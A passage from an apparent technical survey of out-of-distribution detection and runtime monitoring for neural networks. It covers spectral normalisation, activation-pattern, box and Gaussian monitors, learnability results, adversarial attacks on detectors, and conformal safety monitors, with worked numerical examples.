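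The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods and says it detects OOD inputs as well as a deep ensemble does. The 2021 comparisons only partly support the second claim. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, SNGP matched the ensemble on Tiny ImageNet but did worse on images of house numbers. With CIFAR-100 networks, it scored 0.789 on Tiny ImageNet, against 0.830 for the ensemble. The survey also notes that SNGP doesn't capture the uncertainty that an ensemble reveals through disagreement between different networks that fit the same data.

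### Does spectral normalisation cause the gains?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues report the most striking evidence for preserving distance. An older method that combines a network with a Gaussian process had an AUROC of 0.498 on house numbers, no better than chance, and 0.959 with their constraints. However, they also switched from a network without residual connections to one with them, which may explain much of the gain because a residual block passes its input on even without a norm limit. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections may contribute to their own results too.

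*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The networks were trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the OOD images were house numbers or the other five classes. Adding spectral normalisation and a residual connection to the same base network raised one detector's score on house numbers from 0.544 to 0.628, where 0.5 is chance. A second detector, which does not use class labels, still ranked house numbers as more familiar than the training classes, and its score on the other five classes rose only from 0.456 to 0.505. The paper concludes that the second detector depends on feature quality, not on the norm limit.

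*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested DDU on brain signals recorded while people imagined moving. Applying spectral normalisation to all the convolutional layers that were not already constrained, instead of only the second-to-last one, made no significant difference to OOD detection. This is evidence against the idea that the whole network must preserve distances, but both versions used some normalisation, so the comparison does not show what happens without any.

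These tests suggest that spectral normalisation helps some detectors, particularly those with a suitable output layer. The gains on images cannot come from the guaranteed lower bound, because the norm limits used are too high for the guarantee to apply.

### One-class detectors with a certificate

A detector can also use a Lipschitz bound without preserving all distances. A one-class detector learns only from familiar inputs and gives each new input a single score for how unfamiliar it is. Béthune and colleagues (2023) built such detectors from 1-Lipschitz networks, so changing the input by ε changes the score by at most ε.

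Suppose the alarm sounds above a score of 2. If an input scores 2.7, no change to the input smaller than 0.7 can silence the alarm, and if it scores 1.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can set it off. This is the same reasoning as in the margin test, but it certifies the alarm instead of the predicted class.

A 1-Lipschitz score s can also prove that an input is far from the data. If s is at most 0 at every training input x̄, then

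s(x) ≤ s(x̄) + ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ‖x − x̄‖.

A score of 3 therefore proves that the input is at least 3 away from every training input. An input with a low score can still be far from the training data, since a detector that always returns 0 also satisfies the inequality. Training therefore has to make the score rise with distance as fast as the bound allows.

Ordinary ReLU networks are poorly suited to preserving distance. Glazunov and Zarras cite a proof that such networks cannot represent even |x| if every layer has a norm of at most 1. The function |x| is the simplest distance score, the distance from a single training point at 0. For example, a first layer that turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2) has norm 1. ReLU keeps only the positive entry, and a last layer that adds the two entries and divides by √2 returns |x|/2, half the true distance.

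An activation function called GroupSort fixes this by sorting small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. In the example it returns (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Subtracting the second entry from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|, and this last layer also has norm 1. With suitable weight matrices, such networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1.

As with the margin test, an underestimated norm or a rounding error can invalidate the certificate, and a certified decision can still be wrong. For example, an OOD input that scores 1.5 raises no alarm, and neither does any input within 0.5 of it.

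## Monitors that record neuron activations seen in training

An activation monitor stores an outline of the activations (a network's internal values) that the training data produced, and raises an alarm when a new input's activations fall outside it. It is simpler than a detector that measures distance or density among features, which needs a threshold and whose alarm means only that a score passed it. Activation monitors come mainly from researchers in formal methods, who wanted alarms with an exact meaning, and they work on already trained networks.

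### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron in a late ReLU layer was on (above zero) or off. With three neurons, an image that activates only the last one has the pattern 001. After training, they ran the training images through the network and stored the patterns of the correctly classified ones, with a separate set for each class. In operation, the monitor checks whether each new pattern is in the set for the predicted class and raises an alarm if it is not.

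The sets are stored as binary decision diagrams, which Clemont also uses. A lookup takes time at most proportional to the number of neurons, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the class score.

Forty neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, which means that many ordinary images produce one that never occurred in training. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. If the stored pattern is 001, a distance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, there are 821 patterns within a distance of 2 of each stored pattern, including the stored pattern itself.

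Cheng and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network that misclassified 119 of 10,000 images. The table shows their percentages as counts. The false positive rate is the share of correctly classified images that raised an alarm.

| Hamming distance | Alarms | Errors among them | Share of errors detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
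| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Widening the set made each alarm more likely to indicate a network error, but the monitor then missed most errors. Widening worked better on German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), where the monitor covered 21 neurons for the stop sign alone. The percentages match a sample of 240 images. Without widening, 79 images raised an alarm, and the network had misclassified 8 of them. Widening to a distance of 3 left 11 alarms, including 6 errors, so it removed 66 false alarms and missed only two more errors. Neither test included OOD images.

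On/off patterns record whether each neuron is active, but not how strongly. Scaling up an input to a ReLU network without biases therefore leaves its pattern unchanged, so this monitor, like the margin test, can miss a sensor value in the wrong units.

### Boxes around clusters

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) stored the range of values each neuron took in training. The ranges of several neurons together form a box. The monitor raises an alarm if a new activation lies outside every box of the predicted class. This check takes at most two comparisons per neuron for each box.

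*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons. Five training inputs of one class produce the activations (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The smallest box around them runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second.

Most of this box is empty, since three points lie at the upper left and two at the lower right. A clustering algorithm can separate the two groups so that each gets its own box. The first box runs from 0.1 to 0.2 horizontally and from 0.5 to 1.0 vertically, and the second from 0.6 to 1.0 horizontally and from 0.2 to 0.3 vertically. Together they cover an eighth of the area of the single box. Suppose the network assigns two new inputs to this class.

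| New activation | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.7) | No alarm | No alarm |
| (0.7, 0.7) | No alarm | Alarm |

Each value in (0.7, 0.7) is ordinary on its own, but no training input produced both together. A monitor that uses the single box misses this combination, while one that uses the two smaller boxes detects it.

Smaller boxes also raise more false alarms. If a box encloses m training activations and a new input comes from the same distribution, each of the m + 1 inputs is equally likely to have the highest value for a given neuron, and likewise the lowest. The probability that the new input falls outside the range is therefore at most 2/(m + 1) for one neuron and 2d/(m + 1) for d neurons. With 40 neurons and 6,000 training inputs, this limit is 1.3%. With clusters of 100 inputs, it is about 79%, too high to rule out frequent false alarms.

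Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and used the remaining classes as OOD data. Their charts show that adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes removed the false alarms and often barely changed how many OOD images the monitor detected. On MNIST with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% also removed all false alarms, but the monitor then detected fewer OOD images. GTSRB had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

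The monitor took about 2 seconds for 10,000 MNIST images when it covered four layers. The on/off monitor took 17 seconds with one layer of 40 neurons, and building it for a layer of 84 neurons used up 8 gigabytes of memory.

### What an alarm proves

When either monitor raises an alarm, the activation is outside the stored set, so no training input used to build the set for that class can have produced it. Unlike a detector's error rate, this guarantee holds whatever distribution the new input comes from. It assumes that the deployed network computes exactly the same activations as when the set was built. On a machine that rounds differently, the activation of a training input that defines the edge of a box could fall just outside it.

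The guarantee does not make every alarm useful, because an ordinary photograph can produce a slightly higher value than any training image. Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result for boxes that have converged, meaning no further input from the known classes would enlarge them. An alarm then shows that the input does not belong to the predicted class. But no finite dataset can establish that the boxes have converged.

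The absence of a warning proves much less than a warning does, because a box also contains combinations of values that never occurred in training. If the training activations filled a ball, the ball would take up 79% of the smallest box around it in two dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten. An unfamiliar input can produce activations in the empty part of the box, or feature collapse can give it the same activations as a familiar input. The network can also misclassify an input that resembles the training data.

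Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by also storing boxes for misclassified training inputs. If an activation lies in both a box for correct outputs and a box for wrong ones, their monitor labels it uncertain.

When the monitor raises no warning, engineers can still prove something about the network's output. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes how to verify the layers after the monitored one for every activation in the box. Suppose the last layer computes a steering command 2h₁ − h₂ from the two neurons in the example, and commands above 2 are unsafe. In the single box, h₁ is at most 1.0 and h₂ is at least 0.2, so the command never exceeds 1.8. If the monitor raises no warning, the command is below the limit, although it may still steer the wrong way. This proof does not require verifying the earlier layers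 or reasoning about the pixels, which are the hardest parts to verify.

### Widening the set for small changes

Cheng, one of the inventors of the on/off monitor, found that slight changes in lighting caused too many false alarms on a small test track. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) therefore calculates a range of values for each neuron around each training input. The range contains the neuron's value for every input in which no number differs from the training input by more than Δ. The method then builds the box around all these ranges.

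For example, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ has the value 0.8 on the training input (0.5, 0.2). If each input can change by up to Δ = 0.01, the value can change by up to (2 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.03, so the monitor stores the range from 0.77 to 0.83. It computes the next layer's ranges from these in the same way. If the monitor stores on/off patterns, it accepts either state for a neuron whose range includes both.

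An alarm now guarantees that every training input differs from the new input by more than Δ in at least one coordinate. Engineers can instead apply Δ to the output of an earlier layer, and the guarantee then applies to distances between that layer's outputs.

The widening uses a Lipschitz bound. If distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, the neuron 2x₁ − x₂ has Lipschitz constant 3, which is why Δ was multiplied by 3. Through several layers, the calculated change never exceeds Δ times a Lipschitz bound built from the absolute values of the weights, and it can be much smaller where a ReLU stays off for every nearby input. The result may still be too wide, because the calculation treats neurons as if they varied independently. If two neurons both equal x₁, their difference is always zero, but the method allows it to vary by 2Δ in either direction.

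When the monitor raises an alarm, a Lipschitz bound can also give a minimum distance between the new input and the training inputs used to build the box. Suppose a neuron has Lipschitz constant 4 and its largest recorded value is 1.0. If a new input produces 1.6, it must be at least (1.6 − 1.0)/4 = 0.15 away from each of those training inputs.

On the test track, a network computed waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. The robust monitor lowered the false positive rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, which at ten images per second is still one false alarm every 80 seconds on average. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before, but gives no figure.

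The guarantee has a drawback if someone attacks the network. Cheng's monitor keeps one stored set for all classes, so it never raises an alarm for an adversarial example within Δ of a training image, even if the network misclassifies it. Cheng also found that some monitors that raised no false alarms raised few alarms at all.

### Gaussian monitors

A single unusual training image can widen a box. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) replaces the highest and lowest values with the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, calculated for each neuron and class. About 95% of values lie in this range if they follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution.

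Most inputs still have a few neurons outside their ranges. With 40 independent neurons, only 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of familiar inputs would have every neuron in range. The monitor therefore counts the neurons inside their ranges and raises an alarm if there are too few. This loses the box monitor's guarantee that training inputs never raise an alarm.

The method also treats each neuron separately. For the five training points above, the ranges run from −0.30 to 1.10 and from −0.04 to 1.16, so the monitor accepts (0.7, 0.7), just as the single box did.

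Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiments with known and unknown classes on the same four datasets. They set the threshold so that both monitors had similar false alarm rates. The Gaussian monitor's detection rate was mostly similar to or better than the box monitor's, with the clearest gain on CIFAR-10. They also compared layers on MNIST. In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of all alarms that were false.

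| Monitored layers | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| 6 to 8 | 7.5% | 79.5% |
| 5 to 8 | 9.8% | 80.0% |

This kind of false alarm rate depends on how many OOD images the test contains. If half the images were OOD, the 7.5% for layers 6 to 8 would mean that 6.4% of familiar images raised an alarm. The share of alarms that are false would be far higher where OOD images are rare.

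Histograms from Hashemi and colleagues show that the activations of some neurons fit the Gaussian assumption well and others do not. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. However, it guarantees only that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and guaranteeing 95% takes about 4.5. A monitor with ranges that wide would detect fewer unusual values.

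### Monitoring an object detector

A street scene can contain dozens of objects, so the monitor cannot use a single predicted class to select a stored range. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) kept one range per neuron for all images. They monitored PolyYolo, a network that locates and labels objects, and calculated the ranges from 500 images in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

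They set the threshold with another 100 Cityscapes images. For each new image, the monitor calculates the share of these 100 that have at least as many neurons outside their ranges as the new image does. It raises an alarm if that share is about 5% or less. The expected false positive rate is therefore about 5%, if new in-distribution images resemble the 100.

The table shows alarms per 100 images for monitors on two neighbouring layers.

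| Images | Last ReLU-type layer | Layer before it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Cityscapes | 3 | 6 |
| Random noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Random noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| FGSM attack, strength 0.02 | 65 | 61 |
| FGSM attack, strength 0.04 | 92 | 89 |
| KITTI (another driving dataset) | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 (another driving dataset) | 100 | 100 |

Even the mildest noise made PolyYolo miss many objects, though it still found large ones, and the monitor rarely raised an alarm. The monitor rejected every KITTI image, although KITTI also shows driving in a German city. It may have responded more to the camera or image processing than to the scene. If so, a car maker that changed its camera might get an alarm on every image.

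### Combining Gaussians with boxes

*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) divides each class into clusters, as the box monitor does, and then calculates Gaussian ranges for each cluster. The monitor compares a new activation with the nearest cluster, and the neurons vote as before. In the two-neuron example, this can exclude the empty space between the two groups without letting one extreme point set the edge of a range.

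The 2024 experiments measured detection only of out-of-model-scope inputs, which are those that the network got wrong. The threshold let 90% of correctly classified images pass, so the false positive rate was about 10%. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that each monitor detected.

| Network and inputs | Gaussian monitor of 2021 | With three clusters per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | 10.8% | 21.7% |
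| CIFAR-10, traffic signs | 19.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, textures | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| GTSRB, ordinary test images | 41.1% | 49.9% |
| GTSRB, CIFAR-10 images | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, textures | 73.4% | 76.6% |
| GTSRB, Chinese traffic signs | 49.1% | 62.8% |

A monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of images would detect about 10% of the errors. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the 2021 monitor was therefore hardly better than chance, and the combination was only about twice as good as chance. The next section covers how well unfamiliar activations predict errors in general.

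Monitoring only the most influential quarter of the neurons lowered the detection rate on these images from 21.7% to 19.6%. A single joint Gaussian for all the neurons also accounts for neurons that vary together, without using clusters, and it detected 24.2% of the images. It did better than the combination on six of the eleven kinds of CIFAR-10 input and worse on the other five.

### Graded scores and recent work

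A box monitor outputs only yes or no, while most OOD detectors give a score that lets engineers choose the threshold. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) scores inputs by how well the training data cover their neuron states, accounting for each neuron's influence on the output. The method outperformed 21 earlier ones across three benchmarks.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) also gives the box monitor a graded score. Its method, BBAS, counts how many monitored values lie outside the best-fitting box. For convolutional layers, where each channel applies one filter across the whole image, BBAS records each channel's highest and lowest values and the share of positions where it is active.

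The best version averages this count over all classes, weighted by the network's class probabilities. The table compares it with plain confidence and with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training features. The false positive rates are for a true positive rate of 95%.

| Training data and OOD images | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, nearest features | AUROC, BBAS | False positives, confidence | False positives, BBAS |
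|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very different | 0.907 | 0.930 | 0.945 | 31.7% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 48.2% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100, very different | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.887 | 58.7% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100, similar | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 54.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet, very different | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.951 | 51.5% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, similar | 0.760 | 0.711 | 0.786 | 65.7% | 66.2% |

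BBAS detected images very different from the training data much better than confidence did, but had no clear advantage on similar images with CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Adding earlier layers improved detection of very different images but not of similar ones, which have the same edges and colours as the training data. On two transformer networks, however, BBAS detected similar images better than every other method compared, with AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.830 against 0.801 and 0.790 for the best other methods.

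Averaging over classes means that even a training image can raise an alarm. Suppose the network gives a training image a 90% probability of belonging to its own class and 10% to another. If the image's activation lies inside a box of its own class but has 50 values outside the nearest box of the other class, the image scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5, which could raise an alarm. The version that uses only the predicted class keeps the original guarantee, because any score above zero means that the activation lies outside every stored box of that class.

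Plain box monitors are also still used. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies one to a network that finds runways, an application covered in a later section.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, July 2026) trains a second network on examples of correct and wrong outputs to predict errors from the monitored network's activations. The method reads activations at five points in the network and describes them by their frequency content, their patterns at several scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. "Spectral" here refers to the frequencies in a signal, not to the spectral norm. The method doesn't store a set of familiar activations, so its alarms carry no guarantee.

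The paper's hypothesis is that frequency content changes more between layers when the network makes an error. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct outputs. The two distributions overlap so much that, if both are roughly normal, this measure alone would have an AUROC of only about 0.54.

The full detector had an average AUROC of 0.790 over three training runs, but the runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one did no better than chance. In the first run, removing one of the frequency components raised the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, which suggests that most of the detector's performance came from the other features. On a smaller network, the detector scored 0.519 and plain confidence scored 0.505. The confidence result is surprisingly low, because classifiers are usually less confident about the images they get wrong.

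## Experiments on whether out-of-distribution alarms catch errors

OOD monitoring relies on the assumption that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on unfamiliar ones. One activation monitor caught wrong outputs on ordinary CIFAR-10 images hardly more often than random alarms would, which casts doubt on this assumption. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested it directly in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a monitor's real task is to detect the inputs that the network gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope inputs.

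Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data, but two networks trained on the same data make errors on different inputs.

### A perfect OOD detector that misses errors

Suppose a network receives 1,000 inputs, 200 of them OOD, and a perfect OOD detector monitors it.

| Inputs | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 760 | 40 | Accepts all 800 |
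| OOD | 120 | 80 | Rejects all 200 |

The detector has an AUROC of 1, yet it catches only 80 of the 120 errors (67% recall), and only 80 of its 200 alarms are for errors (40% precision). The monitor still raises accuracy from 88% on all inputs to 95% on the accepted ones, but it lets through 40 wrong answers and rejects 120 correct ones.

Guérin and colleagues looked for this effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers (SVHN). They paired each training set with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained test images they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial examples. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. Since they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect detector.

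For new classes, the detector's median recall of errors was below 0.93. Its precision was always 1, because a network cannot correctly classify an image from a class it was not trained on. Recall was lower for the altered and attacked images, and precision fell too, because the networks still classified many of them correctly. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. These accuracies do not show at what brightness the images become OOD.

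The share of errors that an OOD detector catches also depends on how common new classes are. If a network is 93.7% accurate on familiar classes and half of the images belong to new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred belongs to a new class, 10,000 images include 100 new-class images and about 624 errors on familiar ones, so the same detector catches about 14% of the errors.

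Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios. The monitors ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection. For example, the box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues conclude that the best OOD detector is not always the best error detector, though they report the pairwise tests and not how often the two differ. For every monitor except the box monitor, they chose the best threshold using the test labels, which engineers would not have for future inputs.

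Training can create the same conflict. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a CIFAR-100 network trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. Compared with ordinary training, CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as OOD, but the network's confidence predicted its errors less well.

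Misclassified training images are often outliers that stretch a monitor's boxes, so leaving them out is an easy way to improve the monitor. In Guérin and colleagues' study, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving these out when building a simple box monitor raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision stayed at 0.68.

### Uncertainty and distance are different questions

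Guérin and colleagues object to the goal of detecting OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues (2025), argues that the usual scores do not even measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A confidence score measures how strongly the network's output favors one of the known classes, and a feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal values are.

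Detectors based on feature distance can fail to recognize new classes. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then given pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

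High uncertainty can also mislead, because a network may be uncertain about images from the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, so more than one label could apply. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. In a similar test with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the threshold accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than chance. However, the task and possible answers are the same for the caption pairs, so BART may get many of them right, and accepting those would not be a mistake by Guérin and colleagues' standard.

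Some of these failures would remain however well a detector used the features. To estimate how many, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and OOD images. No real detector has this information. If the oracle reaches an AUROC of 0.95, they call the remaining 0.05 irreducible error. The name is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups, and a curved one might separate them better. Still, the best real detector they tested always did worse than the oracle.

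Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. Measuring distance only along the directions that best revealed a particular OOD dataset raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made others harder to detect, so engineers cannot choose them without knowing which OOD inputs the system will receive.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

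OOD detection improves slowly as models get larger. ViT-G/14, a large image network pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on new classes similar to those in ImageNet. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it accepted 56% of these OOD images, compared with 77% for the much smaller ResNet-50. Some other large models improved partly because their pretraining data included the images used as OOD data.

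*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that higher accuracy is not a reliable sign of better detection either. It compared 56 networks with the same ResNet-50 design but different training, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets.

Ensembles and related Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about which weights fit the data. More training data reduces that uncertainty, but OOD inputs can still occur. In a test with a Bayesian output layer and three classes, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. This argument is strongest for a single layer, because large networks can fit the same data and still give different outputs on other inputs. That may be why ensembles did well in the comparisons with SNGP.

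Outlier exposure trains a network to assign equal probability to every class on a collection of OOD images. For a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs in the collection. It also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift, where the network should usually classify the image correctly rather than reject it.

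Engineers can instead add a class for "anything else", but they must guess what it should contain. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as out-of-distribution but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A generative model seems to avoid these problems because it estimates p(x), the probability density of familiar inputs. By Bayes' rule, however, the odds that x is OOD depend on the ratio

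p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and p(x) alone does not determine it. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although nearly all OOD inputs lie on the right. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model centred far to the left describes the familiar inputs terribly, but it ranks inputs from left to right and so reaches 0.92. Only someone who knew where the OOD inputs lay could have chosen it.

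The same conflict appeared with real images. As the researchers deliberately worsened a model's fit to ImageNet features, its OOD detection steadily improved. An image generator trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals from another dataset as OOD reasonably well, but failed badly on textures.

### What a detector can learn without OOD examples

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that OOD detection is not learnable without restrictions on the distributions involved, which explains why no single method works everywhere. OOD detection is learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, whatever the distributions.

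The reason is clearest when the distributions overlap. Suppose one kind of image occurs among both familiar and OOD inputs. The detector should accept such images if OOD inputs are rare and reject them if OOD inputs are common. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so no number of examples can show which case applies.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that OOD detection can be unlearnable for ordinary neural networks even when in-distribution and OOD inputs do not overlap, whether performance is measured by error rate or AUROC. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that learning remains impossible in general even with no limit on the type of detector. A finite training set always leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap could contain either OOD inputs or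 in-distribution inputs that the training set happened to miss.

Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions that make detection learnable. One is that every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

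This may take an enormous number of examples. If each input has d numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one number, then for τ = 0.1 one example in each box of width 0.1 would be enough. That is 10 examples when d is 1 and 10 billion when d is 10. The distance τ is also an assumption about the world, like the Lipschitz constant of a real process, and familiar examples cannot confirm it.

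These theorems describe the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because real data have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and OOD inputs.

### Inputs altered to fool the detector

An attacker can choose inputs that violate such assumptions. Slight changes to an image can make the detector accept an OOD input or raise a false alarm on an in-distribution one.

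Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured both effects. On CIFAR-10, attacks of one kind, which changed each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range, lowered the AUROC of standard detectors to between 0.03 and 0.18. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the detectors mostly ranked the images backwards. PRO, which looks for the lowest confidence near an image, reached at most 0.20.

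The defence scores 25 noisy copies of each image and uses the median score and how much the scores vary. It raised the AUROC to between 0.51 and 0.59, which is still close to guessing. These figures may be too high, because the attacks targeted the original scores and not the defence.

Making the classifier robust does not solve the problem. *HALO* (2025) uses a small two-dimensional example to argue that training must include attacks on both familiar and outlier data. A one-class detector with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has only a weak guarantee at this scale. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 3% of its range can move the image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, so the detector's score can change by up to that amount.

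### Predicting a safety violation instead

Even a monitor that caught every network error might stop a machine needlessly, because a machine can stay safe despite unusual inputs or small mistakes. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with cartpole, a task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The researchers trained a small network as the controller, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting movements were very unlikely under the training distribution, yet the pole stayed up.

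Their monitor therefore predicts whether the system will violate a stated safety property. They write the property in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. For example, a property might be "for the next five steps, the car stays more than 0.3 metres from every wall". The robustness value is the margin by which the property holds, and a negative value means a violation. Here, it is the smallest distance to a wall over the five steps minus 0.3. If a second network predicts distances of 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 metres, the value is 0.2.

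The prediction may be too optimistic, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever the predicted value is below a safety margin C. With C = 0.25, the example would trigger one. The monitor calculates C from its own past mistakes. Five steps after each prediction it knows the true robustness value, and it records how far the prediction was too high. C is large enough to cover a share 1 − δ_t of these recorded errors, and the monitor updates δ_t at every step:

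δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ · (δ − e_t).

Here e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded C and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set the target δ to 0.1 and the step size γ to 0.005. Each time an error exceeds C, δ_t falls by 0.0045, which tends to raise C. Otherwise, δ_t rises by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when errors exceed C at one step in ten. This method, called adaptive conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the distribution of the inputs.

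Its guarantee applies only to the average over a run. With these settings, C is large enough in at least 0.9 − 21/T of T steps, which is 79.5% for 200 steps and 87.9% for 1,000. The failures can cluster where they do the most harm, and in the experiments coverage dropped suddenly in places that were hard to drive through, such as sharp corners. The guarantee would also hold for a useless predictor, because C would grow until the alarm sounded most of the time.

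To keep C small, the monitor saves the movements it predicted badly, sorts them into groups, and trains a new predictor for each group. It then uses whichever predictor best fits the current movement.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in two simulations. In the first, a small car used 21 laser rays to steer through a square hallway, and the researchers removed some of the rays or added noise. In the second, a race car was trained with one other vehicle on the track and then tested with up to five. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

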